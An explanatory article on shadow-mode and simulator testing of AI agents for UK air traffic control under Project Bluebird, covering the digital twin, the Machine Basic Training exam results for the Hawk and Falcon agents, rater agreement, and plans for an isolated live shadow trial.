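# Shadow-mode trials of AI in air traffic control: how they work, how they are made safe and what they can show

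## What a shadow trial is and what controllers do

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and moves them in an orderly way between airports. Air traffic controllers are licensed, and each is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. They tell pilots by radio when to turn, climb, descend or change speed. A shadow-mode trial tests a new system on this work without letting the system affect the traffic. The system receives the same live data as the control room and produces instructions or advice, none of which reaches an aircraft, while the controllers run the traffic as usual.

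Existing tools flag pairs of aircraft that may come too close and predict where each flight is heading, but the controller decides what to do. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in operation automates that decision, despite more than fifty years of research. The closest they identify is ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, which uses hand-built heuristics and is not yet in service. They attribute much of the delay to researchers simplifying the task to suit their favourite technique, to the point where the problem they solved was no longer air traffic control.

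Carvell and several co-authors work at NATS, the United Kingdom's air navigation service provider (the organisation that runs air traffic control in a country or region). Their research is part of Project Bluebird, in which NATS, The Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter are building AI agents. NATS hopes these agents could one day advise controllers. In this field, an agent is any program that decides which instructions to give, whether it uses written rules, optimisation or machine learning.

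### One flight through a sector

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the London Area Control Centre divides up its work. Its airspace has 32 basic sectors. Supervisors combine sectors when traffic is light and split them when it builds, so 5 to 15 combined sectors are usually open. Each has one tactical controller who talks to the aircraft, often with a planning controller alongside.

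An imaginary airliner has left a London airport and is climbing towards its cruising level. Before it arrives in the sector, the controllers have its flight plan, which gives the aircraft type, the route, the levels and speeds the airline wants, and the two airports. They also have a coordination, which is an agreement with the neighbouring sector about where, at what level and roughly when the flight will cross the boundary. In this example, the airliner will enter at flight level 240 (about 24,000 feet) and the next sector expects it at flight level 340. The controller has to get it to climb 10,000 feet without bringing it near other aircraft or letting it stray outside the sector.

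The radar picture comes from a tracking system that merges several kinds of radar with signals broadcast by the aircraft. It updates each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and speed about every six seconds, during which an airliner at 450 knots covers three quarters of a nautical mile. The system shows an aircraft's current position well, but its position in five minutes is harder to predict, because nobody on the ground knows exactly how heavy it is, what the wind is doing around it, or how quickly its crew will respond. Pepper and colleagues think any realistic simulation has to reproduce this uncertainty, since an agent trained only on perfectly predictable aircraft may do badly with real ones.

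The pilot calls on the sector's radio frequency and the controller answers with a clearance, which is an instruction or permission, such as a new heading or level. Pepper and colleagues list only eleven kinds of clearance in common use at the London centre, among them "fly heading", "route direct to" a named waypoint, "climb now" to a given level, and changes of speed or rate of climb. The pilot reads the clearance back and the controller listens for mistakes, because a misheard digit in a level could put the aircraft in another aircraft's path. Near the sector's far boundary, the controller gives the last clearance, an instruction to contact the next sector on its own frequency.

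None of these steps is difficult on its own. Controllers need skill to do them for every flight in the sector at once, over a frequency on which only one person can usefully speak at a time, and to see early enough which flights will get in each other's way.

### The separation minimum, and why controllers want more than that

In the en route airspace for which NATS first trains its area controllers, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. These distances are called separation minima, and they differ in other kinds of airspace. If two aircraft are closer than both minima, there is a loss of separation, which is a serious failure but still some way short of a collision.

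Controllers work to a stricter standard than avoiding losses of separation, so having none is not enough to make an AI system good. Under this standard, called ensured separation, the controller tries to arrange the traffic so that aircraft will stay apart even if nobody issues another instruction. Carvell and colleagues describe this method, which is taught at the NATS college, as "fail-safe".

Their example has two aircraft, BAW123 and AEU666; the numbers here are invented. AEU666 is cruising at flight level 300. BAW123 is at flight level 240, needs to reach 340, and will cross AEU666's track in five minutes. The controller could clear it to climb straight to 340. At 2,000 feet a minute, it would reach 340 by the time the tracks cross, safely 4,000 feet above AEU666. But if it is heavy and climbs at only 1,200 feet a minute, it will have gained just 6,000 feet by then and will be at flight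 level 300, the same level as AEU666.

A controller who had chosen that option would probably notice the slow climb and turn one of the aircraft. That works only if the frequency is free, the pilot hears the call and there is enough time for the turn to take effect. Time can be short, because two airliners meeting head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so a 20-mile gap shrinks to 5 miles in sixty seconds. The safer option is to clear BAW123 only to flight level 290, which is 1,000 feet below AEU666, and to give it the rest of the climb once the two have passed. If the radio then fails, BAW123 levels off and flies underneath. Or the controller can turn AEU666 to pass behind BAW123, which can then climb without a pause. Both options add some fuel or distance, and the controller has to judge which is better.

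If BAW123 went straight up and happened to climb well, there would be no loss of separation. An AI system tested only by counting losses would get full marks for that run, but an instructor would mark it as unsafe technique. Carvell and colleagues argue that good controlling is hard to reduce to numbers for this sort of reason, and that qualified people have to watch the agent at work.

### Separating aircraft and managing flows

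Flow management deals with planned traffic, further ahead than the tasks described so far, which concern individual aircraft over the next few minutes. Flow managers set routes and departure times so that no sector or airport receives more flights than it can handle. If a sector can take 40 flights in an hour and airlines have filed plans that would put 52 into it, flow managers might hold some on the ground and reroute others. In Europe, a central Network Manager at EUROCONTROL shares this work with staff in local flow positions at the control centres.

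An AI system for separation would produce clearances, such as an instruction to turn one aircraft ten degrees left or climb another to flight level 290. An AI system for flow management would produce a plan, for instance a list of delays and reroutes. Project Bluebird's agents produce clearances, while SMART, the planning tool that the US aviation regulator put into limited use in September 2026, produces plans.

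A bad clearance can put two aircraft in conflict within a minute or two, while a bad flow plan delays passengers unnecessarily or, worse, sends too much traffic to one sector. Overload is a safety risk, but the sector's controllers still separate every aircraft by hand and can refuse to accept more, so several people have a chance to intervene before the aircraft are affected. Evidence that a flow tool is fit for use is therefore weak evidence that an agent could be trusted with clearances, even if both went through something called a shadow trial.

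### Shadow mode and its neighbours

Engineers were running shadow trials before the present interest in AI, and have used them on many kinds of equipment. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a planned demonstration of new software for sharing flight data between control centres. The demonstration would use shadow mode to check whether the software could reliably process all the live radar, flight plan and weather information "without direct impact on air traffic". Live trials were to be a separate part of the project. SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, reported that twelve Swedish controllers in Malmö tested a remote control tower by shadowing the daily traffic of Ängelholm airport, 100 km away. The method also suits flow planning. SESAR JU's *SESAR Solution PJ.07-03* records a three-day shadow-mode planning exercise in May 2019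 on bringing military flight plans into the civil flow systems.

European practice distinguishes passive from active shadow mode. In passive mode, the new system processes live data and produces its output, and people at most watch. In active mode, staff at a separate trial position work with the system as though they were in charge. They respond to its alerts and enter the clearances they would have given, but their decisions do not leave the trial position. Projects do not always use the two terms consistently, so it helps to check who could see the output in a given trial and whether it could have reached a pilot by any route.

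The usual European guide to such testing is the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM), last updated in 2010. The firm Think, which helped to write it, argued in ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2022) that its fundamentals remain sound but that it is likely to miss problems in newer concepts, especially those that redistribute tasks between people and machines. An AI agent for keeping aircraft separated is one such concept.

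Shadow mode is one of several ways to run a system, and they differ mainly in how much of the real operation they include.

| Type of trial or use | Are the data live? | Do controllers see the output? | Do aircraft respond to it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | No | Not during the original traffic; reviewers may see it later | No, the recorded tracks are fixed | The original controllers, in the past |
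| Human-in-the-loop simulation | Usually not | Yes, in the simulator | Simulated aircraft do | The controllers or the agent, depending on the exercise |
| Passive shadow mode | Yes | Observers may; the controllers handling the traffic do not | No | The controllers handling the traffic |
| Active shadow mode | Yes | Staff at the trial position do; the controllers handling the traffic do not | No | The controllers handling the traffic |
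| Advisory use | Yes | Yes | Only if a person acts on it | The controller or flow manager |
| Operation with authority | Yes | Normally, if someone supervises | Yes | The system, within set limits |

In human-in-the-loop simulation, real controllers work with the system on simulated traffic. SESAR JU describes a typical case in Rome, where controllers tried out a tool that detects conflicts and another that suggests how to resolve them. Simulated aircraft obey, so everyone can see how a decision turns out. The weakness is that somebody had to design the traffic, or choose which recording to start from. (EUROCONTROL has a flow-management simulator of this kind whose name, confusingly, is SHADOW. It is a simulator, and running it is not a shadow trial.)

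The distinction between shadow mode and advisory use is less clear than it looks in the table. If the controller handling the traffic can see the trial screen and likes what it shows, they may well pass the system's output to an aircraft as an instruction. The trial is then no longer a shadow trial, even though nobody has given the system any authority.

Some setups combine real traffic with simulation. Pepper and colleagues built a digital twin, a simulation of real airspace that draws on recorded data and can take in a live feed. A user can hand one sector to an agent while the surrounding traffic follows its real tracks. When an aircraft enters that sector, it stops following its real track and becomes a simulated aircraft that obeys the agent. The agent therefore gets realistic arrivals and aircraft that respond to it, but a model determines how they respond once they cross the boundary.

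### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out three levels of AI application in its concept paper of March 2024, based on how much they leave to people. A Level 1 system assists a person by improving what they perceive (1A) or helping them choose an action (1B), but the person makes every decision and carries it out. A Level 2 system can select and carry out actions in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with a person who oversees it throughout and can override it. A Level 3 system has full authority, with either a person monitoring it remotely (3A) or no supervision (3B). EASA's paper for a September conference (EASA, 2026) adds a Level 0 for automated handling of information with no link to decisions. Guidance on Level 3 is still at the proposal stage, and EASA took comments on a draft until 12 August 2026.

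On this scale, a tool that suggests headings to a controller would be Level 1B, and an agent that issued clearances while a controller watched would be Level 2. The level describes the system's intended use. During a shadow trial, even a system intended for Level 3 has no authority, so regulators and providers can consider such a trial long before they would consider putting the system into use.

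### What shadow mode promises

A shadow trial can test a system on real traffic without adding risk to aircraft, provided that the trial equipment does not disturb the operational systems and nobody handling traffic acts on the output. Live traffic brings late departures, thunderstorms, military activity and unexpected pilot requests, in combinations that the designers of a simulator exercise might not have thought of. According to CORDIS, the added value of the method is that validation takes place in real time and in real operational traffic.

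The drawback of a shadow trial is that nobody acts on the system's advice, so its effects are never observed. Suppose an agent in shadow mode proposes to turn AEU666 behind BAW123, but the real controller holds BAW123 at flight level 290 instead. The aircraft pass safely, which is evidence about the controller's plan but not the agent's. The agent's turn might have worked just as well, or it might have pushed AEU666 towards a third aircraft four minutes later. The radar recording can't be used to tell which, because AEU666 never turned. From that moment, the real traffic starts to differ from the traffic the agent would have created, a problem known as divergence. The trial also doesn't show whether a busy controller would have accepted the turn, questioned it or failed to notice that it was wrong.

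## Simulator and examination before live traffic

In a simulator, AEU666 would have turned when the agent told it to, and the developers could have seen where it was four minutes later. This is the main reason to test an agent on simulated traffic before connecting it to a live feed. But the test is only useful if the simulated aircraft behave enough like real ones, and someone has to decide what counts as good controlling. Project Bluebird has worked on both problems.

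The project began in July 2021. According to CANSO, the trade association of air navigation service providers, a UK public research funder put £3 million into a five-year research programme (*Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, 2021). The team has more than 40 experts, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird* page.

The Alan Turing Institute aims to do more than advise controllers. It told Karp and Iannotta, for an article in *Aerospace America*, that the researchers wanted to see how close they could get to an agent that controls traffic by itself. They expected regulators to take a very long time over such a system, so they planned to work afterwards on uses closer to adoption, such as decision support.

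In an early trial, an agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London, and air traffic controllers handled recorded traffic in the sector above. The controllers then commented on the agent's work. The institute called the results promising, though Karp and Iannotta give no figures. Controllers' comments also helped correct the simulation, for example where aircraft entered a sector at an unlikely place or the sector had the wrong shape.

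### How the digital twin moves an aircraft

Pepper and colleagues had records of more than 20 million flights, going back to 2016. A radar track shows that an aircraft levelled off at flight level 290 but not why, so the records also include flight plans, controllers' clearances and the coordinations between sectors. When the twin simulates a past day, it moves the aircraft through a reconstruction of the actual wind, but the agent gets only a forecast, as a controller would.

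To simulate a climb, the twin starts from the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), EUROCONTROL's widely used model of aircraft performance. At standard air temperature, BADA's equation for the rate of climb comes down to

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{(T - D)\,V}{mg}\,f$$

where $h$ is height, $T$ thrust, $D$ drag, $V$ airspeed and $mg$ the aircraft's weight. The factor $f$ is the share of spare engine power that goes into gaining height instead of speed.

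In an invented example, an airliner flies at 220 metres per second, has 40 kilonewtons of spare thrust and uses 80% of its spare power to climb. With a mass of 60 tonnes, it climbs at about 2,350 feet a minute. With a mass of 70 tonnes and everything else the same, it climbs at about 2,020 feet a minute. After five minutes the heavier aircraft is about 1,700 feet lower, which is more than the vertical separation minimum.

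BADA gives a single profile for each aircraft type, which leaves such differences out. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, explain how the project adds the missing variation. They keep BADA's equation but replace some of its inputs with curves learned from past flights: thrust and airspeed in a climb, drag and airspeed in a descent. The curve for drag is

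$$D(h) = \mu_D(h) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i(h)$$

Here $\mu_D(h)$ is the average drag at each height for that type of aircraft. Each $\phi_i(h)$ is a typical way in which real flights depart from the average, and the weight $\alpha_i$ sets how strongly a particular flight does so. When an aircraft appears, the twin draws its weights at random from a distribution fitted to real flights, so one simulated Boeing 737 can descend more steeply than the next. The random weights stand in for factors unknown on the ground, such as the aircraft's mass and the airline's procedures. Each flight must still satisfy the equation, so its motion stays physically plausible.

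The twin also draws cruising speeds at random from past flights. Turns vary because a simulated pilot takes time to act on a clearance and the wind acting on the aircraft differs slightly from the agent's forecast.

Pepper and colleagues compared the model's average prediction with that of BADA, the industry's usual choice, on a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in the London centre's airspace, BADA's rate of descent was wrong by 1,009 feet a minute on average and the model's by 566. The average error in airspeed was 23 knots for BADA and 17 for the model. These are clear improvements, but an error of 566 feet a minute, if it lasted, would still add up to more than 1,000 feet, the vertical separation minimum, in under two minutes. The test week also came from the same summer as the training data, which Keane and colleagues date to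 July to September 2019, so it was an easier test than a winter week or one from 2026 would have been.

### The argument for trusting the twin

Keane and colleagues set out their reasons for trusting the twin in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Their broad claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. They leave safety for later work. The argument has four parts, each of which relies on the one before:

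1. The stored data match what happened in the real airspace.
2. A replay in the twin matches the stored data.
3. The twin's predicted trajectories match the replay.
4. Agents receive the twin's information intact, and people can measure and understand what the agents do with it.

Dividing the argument this way helps the team trace an error to its source. For instance, a controller may tell a pilot to descend when ready, while the operational system records an order to descend at once. The simulated aircraft would then begin descending too early, and the developers might waste weeks adjusting a sound trajectory model. To avoid this, the team uses radar to measure how long the real aircraft waited and corrects the label.

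It is harder to judge whether the twin's random variation is realistic enough. Keane and colleagues compare the time that real and simulated 737-800s take to reach the bottom of their descent. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 31.8 seconds, which means that the simulated times would have to shift by that much on average to match the real ones. They have no pass mark, and for now they go by whether the curves look alike and whether each new version of the model does better than the last. They also describe a stricter test, in which the model gives a range for each prediction and the true value should fall inside it 95% of the time.

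So far the assurance case is mostly a plan for collecting evidence, and Keane and colleagues do not claim that the twin has met it. They also report that the twin has no holding patterns or conditional clearances, and that if a controller asks for at least a certain speed, the simulated aircraft flies at exactly that speed. The twin also simplifies the crowded lower airspace around London's airports.

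Unusual events are another weak point, because the researchers still have to set up radio failures and other emergencies by hand. They have begun using language models to write traffic scenarios from a text prompt. GPT-5 met all their benchmarks for traffic without conflicts after it received feedback on its mistakes. The researchers want controllers to judge the scenarios by eye when the requests are more complicated.

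### Copying the college's exercises

For the exams, the twin uses a different model of aircraft motion, which the project copied from the simulator at NATS's training college. This model has none of the random variation described above. The college's training specialists designed the exercises by hand so that particular aircraft come into conflict. If the twin's aircraft climbed a little faster than the college's, a conflict might disappear and the exercise would become easier.

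To check the copy, Carvell and colleagues used logs of exercises that human trainees had completed between November 2024 and June 2025. They gave the twin's aircraft the same clearances at the same moments and measured how far their paths strayed from the originals. College instructors suggested tolerances of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically, because they thought smaller errors were unlikely to change the conflicts. Both figures are half the separation minimum. The results for the three exam exercises were:

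| Exam exercise | Trainee runs compared | Aircraft within both tolerances | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

On average, the copied aircraft stayed within 500 metres and 40 feet of the originals. The team checked each aircraft that exceeded a tolerance to make sure it hadn't created or removed a conflict. Pepper and colleagues made the same comparison for the 31 practice exercises and found average errors well inside both tolerances.

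This is good evidence that the agents faced the exam the college intended, but it isn't evidence about real airspace, because the twin imitated another simulator. Outside the project, NATS has adapted the twin, under the name BLADE, to assess people applying to become controllers.

### Machine Basic Training

Carvell and colleagues adapted their exam framework, Machine Basic Training, from Area Basic, the five-month course that NATS gives new trainees. Trainees learn theory in a classroom and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises, with a colleague playing the pilots. The exercises are set in a fictional sector called Medway. Instructors grade trainees on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. UK regulations set out what the course must cover, so the researchers could use an existing definition of a competent controller.

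Over a year, they held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to decide which parts of the course made sense for a machine. They started from the 39 course objectives that the college tests in practical exercises, and kept most of those on safety, controlling, planning and coordination. They left out radio speech and human factors, which includes things like a trainee's attitude and how they recover from mistakes.

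Some of the omissions make the task easier. An agent sends its clearances as text and the twin accepts several at once, so an agent could send three urgent turns in the same second, which no controller could do by voice. Coordination with neighbouring sectors is fixed in advance, so the agent never has to negotiate it. The team can also switch off the wind for an agent that can't deal with it.

The examination then goes as follows:

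1. The developers run the practice exercises as often as they like, and instructors comment on what the agent does.
2. The agent controls traffic in three exam exercises of 30 minutes each, which the college keeps hidden until then, just as it does for trainees.
3. An instructor watches each run and writes a report, grading every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.
4. A certified assessor reads the reports together, examines the reason for every grade below "fully achieved", and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent passes only if all of them are satisfactory.

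The exam has no fixed pass mark. An assessor may overlook a small mistake that happens once, but will usually fail a candidate who keeps making it. Trainees who pass go on to advanced training, so an agent that passed would only have reached the standard of a beginner, and in fewer subjects than a trainee. An agent that failed could still run in shadow mode without endangering anyone. The exam is useful at this stage because developers can fix the faults it reveals and reviewers learn what to look for later.

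Other researchers can't repeat the exam, because its exercises are confidential. Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC* is an open-source version of the twin, and Carvell and colleagues plan to release a comparable set of open exercises.

### Hawk and Falcon

The team examined two agents. One of them, Hawk, follows written rules arranged in a decision tree. Its developers took the rules from interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training materials. The main rules keep aircraft apart, and others shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below cruising level. In one exercise, Hawk turned two aircraft onto different headings so they could safely swap levels.

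Falcon searches for a good plan instead. It represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints with a level at each, and improves the paths with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. The algorithm tries a batch of slightly different plans, scores them for safety and efficiency, and generates the next batch close to the best ones. A plan counts as a solution only if it meets the agreed exit conditions.

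People wrote Hawk's rules and chose what Falcon should optimise. Neither agent is a learned policy, meaning a program that has worked out from data or trial and error which clearance to give. The agents' grades are therefore weak evidence of how a neural network would perform.

Both agents took the exam in January 2025, and a revised Hawk took it again that August. The assessor's final grades were:

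| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Falcon, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon's only satisfactory grade was for coordination, where its developers had built in the right answer as a constraint. The instructors graded its controlling lower than Hawk's because it tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods the college teaches.

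In January, Hawk let three aircraft miss their exit levels, one of them badly enough to involve two other sectors. The assessor noted that Hawk hadn't told that aircraft to circle while it descended. The developers then changed the rules, and in August every aircraft reached its exit level. They also made Hawk identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance, and the assessor's comments on its planning improved.

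Safety was the exception. The assessor recorded no loss of separation for either agent, but found several situations in which Falcon hadn't ensured separation. The comments on Hawk list six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance. Hawk apparently gave the headings needed to make that clearance safe only afterwards. That is seven faults in 90 minutes of traffic, or about one every 13 minutes. Carvell and colleagues don't say which round these comments come from, though Hawk failed on safety in both.

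Counting only losses of separation would have revealed no fault in either agent. The exam aircraft also behave predictably, so an unsafe clearance is less likely to cause a loss of separation. With random climb rates, some of Hawk's six failures might have led to one. Carvell and colleagues want to build scenarios with such variation.

The team is also trying to measure ensured separation automatically. Keane and colleagues describe a check that projects each aircraft forward with wide margins of uncertainty and tests whether separation would hold without further instructions. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) uses the twin's trajectory model similarly to work out which aircraft a controller needs to consider together. Its method gives each aircraft a cone of likely climbs or descents, covering roughly 95% of cases, and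 controllers assessed the results on 50 snapshots of traffic. A check like this could find many of the faults that instructors now find by eye, if the cones are about the right width.

Hawk's August result was close to a pass by the number of grades, as Pepper and colleagues describe it, but safety matters most and was the only competency in which the assessor's verdict hadn't changed. Hawk may also have had an advantage the second time. Carvell and colleagues refer to the same three exam exercises throughout, so the developers had probably read a detailed report on Hawk's mistakes in those exercises before it took them again. Keane and colleagues mention 12 versions of the assessment for human trainees, and testing Hawk on a new version would show whether its improvements carry over to unfamiliar traffic.

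### How far instructors agree

These grades depend on human judgement, so Carvell and colleagues tested how consistently instructors give them. In the twin, they replayed 19 runs of about 30 minutes each, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each run independently.

The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means that two instructors ranked the runs in the same order and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The two results are nearly equivalent, because with seven raters and no tied scores, a W of 0.64 implies an average Spearman correlation of 0.58.

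Agreement was far lower when the team repeatedly shuffled the scores at random, so chance can't explain the result. The instructors were also as consistent in scoring agents as in scoring trainees, even though Falcon's methods look unlike what the college teaches and instructors might have disagreed about whether unfamiliar methods were bad.

Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but a correlation of 0.59 seems moderate, since two instructors could still often disagree about which of two runs was better. Rank correlations also ignore strictness, so two instructors would correlate perfectly even if one marked every run a grade lower than the other. The team also calculated an intraclass correlation that takes strictness into account, and reports a similar result.

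One instructor's grade for one run is therefore a rough measurement. The college partly compensates for this with three runs, written reasons and a separate assessor, although the agreement study didn't test the assessor's final verdicts. Having more instructors grade each run would also help. By the standard formula for combining raters, the average grade from seven instructors whose grades correlate at 0.59 has a reliability of about 0.9.

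Some grades also have firmer support than others. Anyone can check Hawk's improvement in coordination by looking at whether its aircraft reached their exit levels, while its improvement in planning depends much more on the instructors' opinion.

### Planning ahead in real time

A simulator can pause during training while an agent calculates, but in an exam with an instructor watching, the traffic keeps moving. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS describes an agent that could keep up only after the team limited how far ahead it planned. It then responded quickly, but it struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and failed.

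Cannon doesn't name the agent. Falcon seems more likely, because it optimises whole paths through the sector, although Hawk failed coordination and returned later in the year, as Cannon said this agent would. The further ahead an optimiser plans, the more numbers it has to choose together. If it plans for ten aircraft with five waypoints each, and every waypoint has two coordinates and a level, it has to choose 150. Planning half as far ahead roughly halves that and speeds up the search, but the optimiser then can't detect a conflict 12 minutes away until the aircraft are closer together and there are fewer ways to solve it.

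Cannon concluded that the agent's design was sound and that processing power was the problem. Faster code could well let the agent plan further ahead, but it's less clear that this would improve safety. Both agents failed on safety because they gave clearances that didn't ensure separation. The time limit will matter again in the project's planned shadow trial, since nobody can pause live traffic.

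Cannon also calls the January exams a "live trial". Every aircraft in them was simulated, so "live" can only mean that the agents ran in real time in front of instructors. Karp and Iannotta use almost the same words for the shadow trial, which is a different test.

### Learned agents and later rounds

The project has also trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns to favour those that earn more reward. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) used a simple artificial sector with one or two aircraft. A controller can choose from well over 100 instructions for each aircraft, which makes learning slow, so the agent was given only three options for steering: turn ten degrees left, turn ten degrees right, or do nothing.

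An agent like this could easily flood the radio frequency with small corrections. The first version gave an average of 113 instructions per run with two aircraft. A penalty for frequent instructions cut the average to 14.5 and led the agent to give turn instructions in quick bursts. The researchers then added a program that merges each burst into a single clearance, so seven 10-degree turns become one 70-degree turn. This halved the average to 7.2.

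Those runs only required the agent to follow routes. When it also had to keep two aircraft apart at the same level, it caused one loss of separation in 100 runs. A comparison agent, trained to choose directly from 37 possible actions, caused nine. The merging method clearly helped, but the agent using it still gave an average of 81 instructions a run, or one every 22 seconds in a full 30-minute run. That is about 40 per aircraft, and the criterion for success was no more than 30. The researchers trained climbs and descents separately, with a single aircraft, and left combining them with conflict avoidance for future work.

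This is a long way from the exam, where Hawk and Falcon completed full exercises without a loss of separation. The researchers report no exam grades for the learned agent. Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents in the project, but the two exam rounds in 2025 covered only Hawk and Falcon. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) mentions no further round. Carvell and colleagues name a future candidate, which Kent and colleagues describe in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026). Pepper and colleagues class it as rules-based, so the next agent to take the exam may not be a learned one either.

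## Running the system beside a live control room

Karp and Iannotta describe a plan by Project Bluebird's partners to run an agent on live traffic at Swanwick, home of the London Area Control Centre. The agent would receive real aircraft positions and other information that controllers have, but would give its clearances to copies of those aircraft in the digital twin. The researchers would then compare its work with that of the controllers on the operations floor.

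The plan for shadow trials sounds more modest than the original aim. In July 2021 the University of Exeter announced that the partnership would develop the science for the first AI system "to control a section of airspace in live trials". In 2023, IBTimes UK quoted Richard Cannon of NATS as aiming for shadow trials by the end of the project in 2026. He stressed that the system would have no authority over real routes.

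No results from the trial appear to be public, and it isn't clear whether the trial has taken place. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had recently gained access to a live data stream, but that the twin's ability to handle one was still in development. The latest sources are two papers from November 2026, and neither mentions a live trial. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched Hawk and Falcon in simulated exercises. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) states that details of how agents may be deployed "remain unspecified". The team may have run the trial and not yet published the results, but it seems at least as likely that the trial has been delayed.

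According to Pepper and colleagues, once an aircraft's copy enters the agent's sector and begins to follow the agent's instructions, it stays simulated until it leaves the airspace. It may therefore fly through later sectors among copies that follow the recorded or live tracks of real aircraft and won't move out of its way.

The choice of sector will affect how hard the trial is. An earlier trial on recorded traffic used London Middle, which lies between flight levels 215 and 305. Most aircraft there are climbing or descending, according to *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions*, and descent is the hardest phase of flight for the twin to predict.

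### What arrives as data and what people only say

An agent can use only what reaches it as data. Controllers also learn a good deal by listening and talking:

| Input | What arrives as data | What people may only say |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft positions | Radar tracks and, for many aircraft, the level the crew has selected | A pilot's report of a technical problem |
| Flight plans | Aircraft type, route, requested levels and speeds | A change the crew has just asked for |
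| Weather | Forecasts of wind and temperature | A report of turbulence, or a request to go round a storm |
| Agreements between sectors | The agreed level, place and time of transfer | Details that two controllers settle by telephone |
| Clearances | The controller's entry in the control system | The exact words and the pilot's readback |
| Sector layout | Which sectors are open or combined | A supervisor's warning that the layout is about to change |

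Weather is the weakest of these feeds. Keane and colleagues plan to use forecasts that come every hour or every three hours. The hourly ones have a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree, or 15 nautical miles from north to south, so a thunderstorm can fit between two grid points. The forecasts also cover only wind and temperature, so an agent could see three airliners turn left one after another but not the storm they were avoiding. The project has tried out a display that lays rain and cloud data over the traffic, but Keane and colleagues don't list such data in the live feed.

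Clearances are easier to obtain, because controllers at the London centre enter them into the system as they work. Procter and Rouncefield note that the tools that warn controllers of conflicts rely on the clearances already issued, so controllers have good reason to enter them. A centre that still used paper strips would not have this electronic feed of clearances.

An entry can still differ from what the controller said. This happens with "descend when ready" clearances, which the project corrects in its archive using radar tracks. Keane and colleagues considered checking the radio recordings instead but decided this would take too much work at full scale. Neither method helps much in a live run. Until the aircraft starts to descend, radar can't show how long the crew will wait.

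Speech recognition could fill part of this gap by transcribing the radio exchange within seconds, which would give researchers the exact wording, the readback and the pilot's requests. Researchers have collected air traffic speech for this purpose, for example in the ATCO2 dataset, which *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) cites.

The speech recognition software has to get almost every word right. "Speedbird one two three, climb flight level two niner zero" has ten words. If the software recognises each word correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole clearance right only about 60% of the time. Some errors matter more than others. If the software gets a digit of the callsign wrong, it assigns the clearance to another aircraft. If it misses "flight level", 290 could be a level, a heading or a speed.

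The trial can catch many of these errors by checking the callsign in the text against the few on the frequency at the time, and the instruction against the pilot's readback and the level the crew selects. If the text has 250 but the crew selects 290, the software probably made the error, though the crew may have misheard. The log should keep the audio so that a person can check. Neither Keane and colleagues nor Pepper and colleagues include radio speech among the twin's inputs, so the first Bluebird trial would probably rely on what controllers type.

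### Keeping the trial away from the traffic

At Swanwick, the live data have to leave a building that is part of the country's critical infrastructure. According to Karp and Iannotta, the data go from the operations room to servers in the same building, then to NATS's nearby corporate centre, and from there to a commercial cloud service where the researchers work. Cannon described the flow as strictly one-way, with firewalls and "no way in". NATS expected to have the equipment in place by Easter 2025.

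An operator can enforce a one-way flow with a firewall, a set of rules about what traffic may pass, but somebody can set the rules wrongly. A stricter device, a data diode, has a transmitter on the control room's side and only a receiver on the other, so no setting can make data flow back. Karp and Iannotta don't say what NATS uses beyond the firewalls.

Strict isolation makes it harder for the trial system to recover lost messages. Computers normally confirm each message and request any that go missing, but the receiving end of a one-way link can't send requests back. The sender therefore has to number its messages so that the receiver can detect when one is missing, and may send important ones twice.

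Even with a one-way link, a trial can disturb live service in two other ways. If it keeps requesting data from an operational computer, it may slow that computer down. The trial can avoid this by copying data that the computer already sends out. People can also cause disturbance, so the trial display should be out of sight of the working controllers, and the trial staff should have no radio transmitter, no telephone line to the sector and no login for the operational system.

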